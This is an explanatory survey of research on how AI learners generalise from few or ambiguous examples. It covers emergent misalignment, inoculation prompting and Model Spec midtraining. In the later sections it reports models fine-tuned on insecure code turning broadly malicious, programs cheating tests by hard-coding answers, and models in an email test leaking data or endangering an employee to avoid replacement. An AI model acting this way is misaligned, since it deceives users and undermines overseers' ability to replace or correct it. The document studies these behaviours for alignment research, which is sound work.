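*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how short such codes can be for language models. It defines a task's complexity, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. Such a program might put a few worked examples in the model's prompt or fine-tune the model on a small dataset. Its length includes the compressed examples but not standard software.

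On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Such gains depended on pretraining. The smaller Olmo3-7B reached 67.6% after pretraining, but with random weights it never scored above 1.1%, however long the program.

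These lengths are upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. They also exclude the search for the program, in which the researchers used training problems with known answers and tried many settings. The experiment shows that a short code for the ability exists, but a learner with a few ambiguous examples might still settle on another concept whose code is just as short.

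### A prior over rewards from related tasks

Earlier tasks can also supply a prior over reward functions. A robot that has done many jobs around the house could start a new one with a prior that favors avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from people. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) built such a prior in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using *meta-learning*, which trains a system to learn new tasks from few examples.

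Their method looks for good starting weights, θ, for a network that computes rewards. For each earlier task, it takes a few demonstrations and adjusts the weights to fit them:

φ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the loss on those demonstrations, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The method then checks how well the reward function with weights φ predicts other demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ to improve that prediction. After many tasks, θ is a point from which a few small adjustments lead to a good reward function for any of them. Staying close to θ has roughly the effect of a bell-shaped prior centred on it. The match is exact for some simple models and only loose for deep networks.

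Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to a target or move an object. After training on 1,004 tasks, the agent received five demonstrations for each new task. The table gives its success rates on new tasks in the same houses.

| Starting weights for the reward network | Going to a target | Moving an object |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.9% | 42.4% |
| Trained on the earlier tasks in the ordinary way | 83.7% | 37.3% |
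| Meta-learned | 90.7% | 52.3% |
| Meta-learned, before any adjustment to the new task | 35.3% | 6.0% |

The meta-learned prior helped most with the harder kind of task, and it also helped in houses the agent had never seen. But ordinary pretraining on the same earlier tasks did worse than starting from random weights (*negative transfer*). Pretraining had fitted one reward function to all the earlier tasks on average, which was a poor starting point for learning a new one. On a simpler map with obstacles and different kinds of ground, learning from scratch performed as well as the meta-learned prior after about 20 demonstrations, as expected if the advantage came from a prior.

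This kind of prior could settle the case of the passenger and the dice. Suppose a learner had first inferred rewards for 100 other vehicles, and 99 penalised harm to a passenger while one penalised the loss of an ornament. It could reasonably start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the passenger, and the pilots' demonstrations would not change them. The reliability of this answer depends on how closely the rocket resembles those vehicles. Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the earlier vehicles had all been cargo drones, the learner would have no grounds for favouring the passenger.

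### A world model, a classifier and a planner

A much more ambitious plan would use transfer to teach an AI what people value. The design that Steiner examined in 2018, which the researcher Abram Demski had called model-utility learning, has three parts:

- A learning algorithm builds a model of the world from unlabelled observations and uses it to predict what will happen.
- A classifier takes this model and some labelled examples of good behaviour, and learns which sequences of events in the model count as good.
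- A planner chooses the strategies that lead to whatever the classifier rates most highly.

Demski's example was an AI that builds bridges. It first explores a simulated environment without labels and learns high-level concepts. People then show it a few good bridges, which should be enough for it to recognise others. The world model supplies the concepts (the vocabulary in the Roman example), and the labelled bridges pick out one of them (the word).

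Steiner found the design appealing but wrote in *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* that it would "immediately, deeply fail". An image classifier can recognise dogs from the texture of their fur or the shape of an eye without learning a dog's outline, and it can treat the grass behind a dog as part of what makes it a dog. A classifier of good behaviour could likewise miss features that people care about or rely on irrelevant ones. It might also divide the world into units other than the objects and people that humans see, so the examples could have more in common under a description nobody had thought of than under the intended one. Steiner thought a world model would help with these problems only in the way that more data would. He also objected that the best explanation of the examples is that people picked them.

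The planner makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the classifier wrongly approves one bad plan in 100,000. A developer who tried it on 1,000 bad plans would have a 99% chance of seeing no mistakes. A planner that searched through ten million bad plans would find about 100 that the classifier approved, and since it looks for the highest score, it could easily choose one of them. Steiner similarly argued that current methods can approximate the concept of a good bridge fairly easily, but that the approximation may fail badly when a powerful agent pursues it as a goal.

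### Alignment by default

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) argues that this kind of transfer might work even without special effort from developers. Wentworth starts from a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would contain all the information about their values, because it could predict everything they do. But giving an AI those values as a goal would still require a rule for identifying them among the molecules. Identifying trees in a molecular simulation of a forest would also require such a rule. Yet researchers have found simple representations of trees in real neural networks trained only to predict their data. These representations are often a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons.

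Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarises whatever about a thing matters far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no predictable difference on the other side of the forest, because random disturbances in the air drown it out. A system that can't keep track of every molecule will therefore predict better using the summary. He thought "human" was also a natural abstraction, and that its summary includes people's values, much as the summary for "tree" includes a branching pattern. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would develop a simple representation of human values.

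A second system, with access to the first, would then learn from data about what people want. Such data are always an imperfect proxy for people's values. Wentworth hoped the second system would find it easier to use the first system's ready-made concept of human values than to work out how people had produced the data. This would require data good enough to point to human values but noisy enough to hide how people produced the data. He warned that such data may not exist.

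Steiner's strawberries show how random label errors could help the intended concept stay ahead for longer. In that example, 1,000 photographs with one mislabelled plastic strawberry favoured "whatever people would call a strawberry" over the intended concept, "real strawberries", by 2,700 to 1, or about 11.4 bits. If earlier training has given "real strawberries" a code 40 bits shorter than its rival's, the intended concept stays ahead for about 3,500 photographs. Now suppose that 10% of all the labels are random errors and the learner accounts for this. The intended concept then gives the plastic strawberry's label a probability of 10% and the rival gives it 90%, so each thousand photographs favour the rival by only 9 to 1. With the same 40-bit advantage, the intended concept stays ahead for about 12,600 photographs.

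Wentworth expected that, for most training objectives, even a little data would be enough to tell the proxy from human values. He imagined developers trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seemed to do what people wanted. He considered the main danger to be that this process favours systems that only appear to work. He estimated a 10–20% chance of success if a simple representation of values existed. Multiplying this by the 70% chance that one exists gives 7–14%, and his overall figure was about 10%. He halved it for the long term, in which the AI would have to help align its successors.

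These percentages are one person's judgement, not measurements. They also show that Wentworth's view is closer to Steiner's than his title suggests. He was more hopeful that a world model would contain a short code for what people value, but he too thought the training data would probably lead the system to something else.

### Which concept the examples select

The plan therefore works only if the learner has the right concept and the examples single it out. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested these two requirements separately for RoBERTa, an early language model. The researchers fine-tuned it to sort sentences into two classes that two rules could separate equally well. One rule depended on grammar, and the other on a surface feature, such as whether a sentence contained a particular word. They did this 3,471 times, on versions of RoBERTa with different amounts of pretraining.

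The models could represent both grammatical and surface features after relatively little pretraining. They began to prefer the grammatical rule only after more than a billion words, and the preference grew stronger with more text. It also varied considerably between pairs of rules. When the surface rule concerned particular words, only the full RoBERTa model usually chose the grammatical rule without extra examples that ruled out the surface rule.

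A network can thus have a concept long before ambiguous examples lead it to use the concept. More text moved the models towards the rule that a speaker of the language would find more natural, which is encouraging for transfer. But RoBERTa is very small by today's standards, and grammar is a much better-defined target than human values. Researchers have since run fine-tuning experiments on far larger models.

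A learner may also take the examples to show something narrower than the intended concept. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* distinguishes a concept that someone defines by pointing to examples from the feature that sets those examples apart in the training environment. On a farm whose only animals are horses and horned cows, "has no horns" picks out exactly the horses. A pig that arrives later also has no horns, but it is not a horse. According to the post, neural networks typically extend the feature to new cases when people wanted them to extend the concept.

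### When nobody can check the result

The researchers who worked with RoBERTa and the simulated houses knew the right answers, so they could check what had transferred. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, argued that how far a system can rely on transfer depends on whether such checks are possible. She considered components that are too complicated to write by hand, such as an engine that predicts how a person would answer a question.

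The system doesn't depend on transfer if the person would think only briefly, because developers can then pick questions at random and ask a real person. Since any question could be picked, they could build a predictor about as good as the one good engine among ten candidates, even without testing every question.

Suppose instead that the system needs to know what the person would conclude after ten weeks of thought, but developers can only run tests of less than two weeks. They have to hope that an engine that is accurate for short reflection stays accurate for long reflection. Taylor preferred to avoid this but didn't think it hopeless, because the behaviour developers can test resembles the behaviour they need.

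She was more worried about systems in which there is no such resemblance. For example, an AI might find the concept "paperclip" in its world model and then make as many paperclips as it can. Developers could check whether the concept correctly predicts what photographs of paperclips look like, but passing this test would be little evidence that the AI's plans for a new manufacturing technology would yield real paperclips. Taylor saw the same problem in value learning, where a model can predict people's behaviour well and still be wrong about their values. Mindermann and Armstrong's rational and anti-rational commuters are an extreme example, since they take the same train but want opposite things. Wentworth similarly conceded that nobody would be able to tell for sure whether alignment by default had worked.

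### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano proposed *learning the prior*, in which people, rather than a neural network, decide how to extend the examples to new conditions. Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), explained a simplified version with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky stands on snow, but in a second, unlabelled set, some stand on grass. The people available to label the second set know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart.

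A network trained on the labelled photographs might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It might equally learn that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit every label, and although nearly all people would favour the one about the dog, the network's inductive bias probably doesn't.

The proposal makes use of that preference by searching for written instructions instead of training a network directly on the labels:

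1. The object to optimise is a text, z, that explains how to recognise each breed.
2. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are. In practice they would compare two at a time, which is easier than giving a number.
3. People also look at single photographs and judge how likely each label would be if a given text were correct. Nobody has to study the whole collection.
4. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so that a computer can score far more texts than people could read.
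5. A search finds the text with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photograph, z), where the sum runs over all the labelled photographs.
6. People use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final network learns from them to label the rest.

The formula in step 5 is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with human judgement as both the prior and the likelihood. Suppose people find the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. If the two predict the labels equally well, the description remains 1,000 times as plausible, however many photographs there are. But if the pixel rule gives each husky's label a probability of 95% and the description gives it 90%, the two become equally plausible after about 130 huskies.

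A network's inductive bias does the most damage when the network has to work in conditions unlike those it learned from. This proposal avoids that by having each network imitate people on the same kind of material it will handle in use, while people generalise from snow to grass when they apply the instructions. In Taylor's terms, developers could test any of the networks by asking a person. The same procedure could in principle be used on Armstrong's rocket, with z describing what the pilots care about. Most people would find "the dice but not the passenger" very implausible, and that judgement is the kind of assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong showed a learner can't get from behaviour.

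Random tests control only the average quality of the answers, so they can miss rare failures. A network that failed on one question in 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of answering 10,000 training questions without a mistake. It would then fail about once in the next 100,000. Barnes notes that if the networks are too weak to imitate people well, their limitations will again affect how the system generalises.

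Barnes called the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and most of the open problems concern the text z. Ordinary training calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the loss, but nobody can calculate a small improvement to a text this way. Developers might instead train a model to imitate texts that people suggest. A text that held everything a large network knows would also be far too long to read. The proposed remedies are *amplification*, in which AI assistants help a person by dividing the work into manageable pieces, and *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about the answer before a human judge.

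Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People recognise dogs largely by unconscious pattern-matching, and it is unclear what instructions would let someone predict how a protein folds. Barnes therefore considered a version in which z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A search could mislabel a snow detector as a "husky detector", since this would fit the labelled photographs just as well. Someone who inspected the network might notice that the supposed husky detector received no information about ears, tail or coat, and reject the note. It is not known whether people could follow a large network in such detail.

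The scheme would also have to compete with ordinary training. Finding instructions that people can use is probably harder than fitting a network to the labels, and a person who has just read about huskies may recognise them less reliably than a network trained on thousands of photographs. The scheme's benefit would appear only with photographs like the husky on grass, so a developer who compared the two methods on held-out photographs from the first set, where every husky stands on snow, would see only its disadvantages.

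## How language models infer a purpose from fine-tuning examples

In Barnes's scheme, people write down what the labelled photographs have in common before anyone applies the lesson to new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning skips that step and uses the examples to change the model's weights directly. The model's behaviour in other situations then depends partly on what it learned to associate with such examples during pretraining. Since 2025, several groups have studied this by changing the purpose the examples appear to serve while keeping the examples the same or nearly the same.

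### Insecure code, with and without a reason

The best-known case comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that such a model begins praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow task is called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the change was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model. The change did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code.

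Secure and insecure code differ both in content and in what they suggest about the assistant, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Betley and colleagues therefore ran another control that kept the vulnerable code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared in models fine-tuned on this version.

Both versions train a model to produce the same flawed programs, so the programs alone can't explain the difference. The request changes what the code implies about its author. Someone who secretly puts a flaw in another person's program is hostile or reckless, but someone who writes the same code for a teacher who asked for it is just helping.

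Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose a hostile assistant would answer a plain request with flawed code nine times out of ten, and a helpful one would do so once in ten. Each such answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is hostile by nine, so four of them would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against into more than 6 to 1 in favour. If the user asks for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, so no number of examples would change the odds. Identical answers carry different information depending on how they came about, as with the teacher who gave 16, 8 and 2.

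The classroom request apparently made some of the broad misalignment depend on context instead of preventing it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on the classroom version, which still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. When the researchers added "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the *system prompt*, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, these models began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. The original model never did so with the same sentence.

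The effect of the request also depends on the model. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on both versions. The runs with plain requests produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the classroom runs produced 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original order. Purpose still had a small but consistent influence on the first step of training, in the expected direction. For 75 groups of test questions, Nadaf calculated how far that step would shift the model from a harmless answer towards a harmful one. The plain requests gave the larger shift in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift that both versions had in common.

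### Old names for birds

The effect also occurs with harmless behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. According to the summary in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the model then acted as if it were from the nineteenth century in general.

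The examples fit the rules "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone of that period would" equally well. Pretraining includes far more text by people who lived in the nineteenth century than by otherwise modern people who use old bird names, so the broader rule is plausibly the more likely one even before fine-tuning. Weakening a model's safety training might explain the answers about dictators, but it would not make the model answer as if it lived in another century.

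Comparisons like the classroom one are possible here too. For a later experiment with bird names, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) prepared sets of examples with the same questions but answers from different lists. One list contains names from the time of the naturalist John James Audubon that are still in use, and another gives modern names for the same birds, which changes the period but not the species. A surviving Audubon name fits either period, so a learner can't use it to distinguish a modern author from one of Audubon's time. Such names are common. A further list of 208 modern bird names shares 53 with the list of surviving Audubon names.

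### Asking for the unwanted trait

If requesting insecure code in the prompt can limit what a model learns from insecure code, developers might use the same trick deliberately. Two groups independently proposed this in October 2025 under the name *inoculation prompting*. When developers have to train on examples with an unwanted trait, they add a sentence requesting that trait to each training prompt. They don't change the answers, and they omit the sentence when they use the model.

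Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to do both. When the training prompts also included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead stated that the model always used capitals, it later answered in Spanish without capitals. The team repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Under a neutral prompt, the version trained with the Spanish statement answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, and the version trained with the capitals statement answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time, although neither combination appeared in the training examples.

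The next experiments tested emergent misalignment. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment that came from three kinds of training data, while the models still learned the narrow habit. The three kinds were the insecure code, code that cheats on its tests, and harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on these odd tastes had produced some misalignment, though fine-tuning on popular tastes had not.

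The content of the added sentence matters. For the insecure code, a prompt that described subtle errors in the assistant's code worked, but neither a meaningless string of characters nor a similarly worded placebo that omitted the errors did. So a change of prompt between training and use is not enough by itself to produce the effect.

Tan and colleagues describe the sentence as "explaining away" the bad intent that the examples seem to show. If the prompt has already called the assistant malicious, bad code is no longer evidence that the assistant would be malicious without that prompt. They also describe the effect in terms of training. When a model chooses between two answers, one example shifts its preference in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to the recorded answer. If a model would answer in Spanish 2% of the time, 1 − p is 0.98 for a Spanish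 example. If an instruction to speak Spanish has raised that probability to 95%, 1 − p is 0.05, so the model learns little from the example.

Another experiment shows that the sentence's effect depends on earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in German under the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers. When these answers came with a standard prompt, the model began answering in German under the Bob prompt too, but when they came with the Alice prompt, it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. If the researchers skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt didn't stop German from spreading to Bob. The Alice prompt was also less effective at preventing the spread when they used capital letters instead of German, and the experiment doesn't establish why.

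Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models could still learn useful skills from flawed examples. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for hard-coding, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than a model trained without the request. With two of the four requests, it performed better than before any training. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, were much less effective.

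Their experiment with restaurant reviews is closer to the problem of the huskies on snow. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and the rest always had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Telling it the same about food or shoe size helped much less. The added sentence explains the pattern without describing anyone's character, so the model doesn't have to adopt the pattern as part of how it judges reviews.

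A request usually works better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four comparisons. Qwen 2 7B was an exception, because none of the requests made it cheat before training, yet they still protected it. If requests worked only by making the model already behave as the examples do, these should have had no effect.

The method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was effective against flattery in mathematics answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request. Developers also can't write a sentence requesting a bad habit they have never thought of, just as moving the coin in CoinRun helps only a designer who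 already suspects that the agent has learned the wrong rule.

### Giving the reasons before the demonstrations

Developers can also try to teach a model the intended lesson before it sees the fine-tuning examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage called *midtraining* between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns from many synthetic documents that discuss its *Model Spec*, a document in which the developer explains how the model should behave and why. The model then learns from demonstrations during fine-tuning.

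Their simplest test used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, both fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Such preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no wider value. Before the fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. After it, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. Since both copies saw the same conversations, the difference between their values must have come from the documents.

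A more realistic test put models in charge of a company's email. The model learned that it might soon be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning conversations were short and included no situations like this.

| Share of harmful actions in the email tests | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the comparison | 68% | 54% |
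| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to reach the same result. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did as well without the documents as with them, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The spec in this experiment discussed fear of replacement and the temptation to justify bad means by good ends, so the documents covered the subject of the test, although the demonstrations did not. The gains therefore show that models can act on a written principle, but not that they can extend it to a subject their training material didn't cover.

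Li, Wichers and colleagues also asked whether the reasons matter or only the amount of guidance. They compared three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing one error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate was 20% with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

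### What it takes to override a stated reason

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which this fails. They invented a world where an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter with rules about qualifications and fair turns, but not cost, or by choosing the cheapest crews. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, first trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about either dispatchers who follow the charter or dispatchers who minimize cost. It then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives led to the same choice. In a second version, 164 of those demonstrations, or 2%, showed the assistant choosing against the motive in the documents.

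| Motive described in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous demonstrations only | Followed it when 2% of demonstrations favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The two motives disagree in all the test cases. The first column repeats the cheese result in a larger model. The second is less alarming than it looks. Few examples undid a lot of midtraining, but their percentage understates the strength of the evidence. All 164 demonstrations that distinguish the motives support the new one, while the other 8,028 fit both and give no evidence about which is right. If each of the 164 were only twice as likely under the new motive, together they would favour it by more than 10⁴⁹ to 1. A Bayesian learner would abandon almost any prior given that evidence, so by that standard the surviving 46% needs explaining. When 10% of the demonstrations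 supported each motive and the rest were ambiguous, both motives from midtraining weakened.

This is still a practical danger, because stray examples get into large datasets and the change was hard to detect. In ordinary conversation, the charter-trained model with the 2% endorsed the charter and recited its clauses about as well as the model without the 2%, so a developer who only asked the two models what they valued would have found no difference.

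Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents about a rule can replace demonstrations of it. The documents covered all seven clauses of their charter, but the demonstrations used only five. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the two clauses missing from the demonstrations from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Part of this gain came from worked examples inside the documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced the examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In another setting, an imaginary version of Python, compliance with rules that the demonstrations left out fell during fine-tuning.

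The effect of charter documents also depends on the training that follows. For a version of Gemma 4, charter documents followed by ambiguous demonstrations raised charter-following by 34%. The gain was 8% when reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task replaced the demonstrations and the model answered without reasoning first. When it could reason first, its output often included ideas from the charter, and sometimes word-for-word quotations, before it chose the cheaper crew anyway.

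These experiments mostly used one training run per condition and an artificial task, and AI companies may have better training methods. The results don't contradict those of the email study, where the demonstrations agreed with the documents. Together, the two studies suggest that stated reasons can resolve ambiguity in the demonstrations but do little to counteract demonstrations that conflict with them.

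### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In the example of the hostile assistant, the learner reasons about who would write such code. Gradient descent has no separate step for such reasoning. It adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. Whether something equivalent happens inside the network is disputed. Nadaf calls one view the *inference* account. On this view, a pretrained model has to represent what kind of author wrote a text in order to predict text by millions of people, and fine-tuning on bad answers shifts that representation in every context at once. On the rival *accumulation* account, fine-tuning changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour too.

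Several findings favour the inference account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice caused broad misalignment in every subject tested, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The difference was small, but it is to be expected if the model responds to apparent intent, since a plausible falsehood looks more deliberate than an obvious mistake.

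In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied the internal features of four open-weight models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them in a misaligned model nearly restored normal behaviour. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, so the models could have learned these characters before fine-tuning.

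Nadaf tried to show that the structure exists before fine-tuning. The Qwen model, not yet fine-tuned, read the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The difference in its internal activity was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing that pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random patterns of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the removal may have prevented learning altogether instead of stopping what the model learned from generalizing.

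Varying the number of subjects that the bad data covers tests the two accounts more directly. If fine-tuning works like evidence about an author, the same amount of bad data should do more harm when it covers several subjects, because bad advice on many subjects suggests bad faith, whereas bad medical advice alone might come from someone who knows no medicine. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains increased broad misalignment. The increase was larger than merging separately trained models or mixing in matched harmless data could explain.

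A third explanation is inductive bias. "Give bad answers" is a simpler rule than "give bad answers about medicine and good ones otherwise", because the second also needs a test for the subject. Tan and colleagues, citing earlier work by Turner and others, suggest that models may generalise broadly because the broad solution is more stable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for models that fitted the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. But narrow solutions do exist, since Tan and colleagues' inoculated models wrote insecure code with very little broad misalignment. The search suggests that ordinary training rarely finds them unless the data is changed or a penalty is added to the loss.

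This explanation and the inference account can both be true. A rule is short to express for a model that already has a concept for it, as "horse" was for Steiner's Roman. If the model already has a concept of a villain, broad misbehaviour would be a simple change.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to describing emergent misalignment in terms of personas. Using a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training examples. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between single prompts. For three of the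 four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer.

When the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change the model's character completely, but it could still change it partially, so that the model expects bad faith mainly in situations like those it trained on.

The format of the examples also affected misalignment. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same content in another form, for example by turning a stated taste in music into a Python function that returns the same sentence, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found that the internal directions of misalignment had almost nothing in common between models trained on bad medical advice and those trained on insecure code, but were similar for medical and financial advice. Nadaf, however,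 found that code shared the same structure as the other subjects. Both may be right about what they measured, because the studies used different models and extracted their patterns differently, one from instructions given before fine-tuning and the other from models after it.

### How much depends on the test

Some of the effect may come from how researchers measure it. According to Nadaf, Betley and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another language model usually grades the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and studies use different cut-offs. The original protocol counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Tan and colleagues required an alignment score below 50 and a coherence score of at least 30, so an answer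 that scores 40 on both scales is misaligned only by the second standard.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or cut-offs, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports a related problem with models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. In one case 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, and in another 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). An earlier study had reported 4.0% for models fine-tuned on misaligned code. At such low rates, the test may be detecting that a model has become strange rather than misaligned.

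*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length explained most of the apparent repair in some experiments where a few good examples had seemed to quickly fix a misaligned model. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

An artefact of the questions or the judge should affect every model given the same test. It can't by itself explain why odd tastes produce misalignment when popular ones don't, or why a sentence about malice protects a model when a placebo sentence doesn't. These comparisons are therefore better evidence about purpose than any single misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* builds such comparisons into its benchmark by pairing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and reporting ability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

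## Prior knowledge written into the loss function

Inoculation prompts and Model Spec documents add information through the data a model trains on. Developers can also add it through the loss function with a *regulariser*, an extra term that favours some rules over others regardless of how well they fit the examples.

### A penalty as a prior

Suppose a learner scores objects by shape and colour. It records each feature as +1 or −1 (round or square, red or blue), and its output is

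w₁ × shape + w₂ × colour.

The output should match the label, which is +1 for round red objects and −1 for square blue ones, the only two kinds in training. Any two weights that sum to 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly. With weights (1, 0) the output depends only on shape, with (0, 1) only on colour, and with (5, −4) on both. For a round blue object, which never appears in training, these three pairs give outputs of 1, −1 and 9.

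A penalty on the weights can choose among these pairs, and Bayes' rule shows what such a penalty assumes. Taking negative logarithms turns the rule's product into a sum:

−log P(w | examples) = −log P(examples | w) − log P(w) + a constant.

The first term on the right is the negative log-likelihood, the kind of loss that behaviour cloning uses. (Squared error is also of this kind, if the labels contain Gaussian noise.) Suppose the prior for a weight is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Then P(w) is proportional to exp(−w²/(2σ²)), so −log P(w) is w²/(2σ²) plus a constant. A learner that minimises

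negative log-likelihood + λw², with λ = 1/(2σ²),

therefore finds the most probable weight under that prior. A σ of 1 corresponds to a λ of 0.5, and a σ of 0.1 to a λ of 50. The heavier the penalty, the more confident the prior is that the weight is close to zero.

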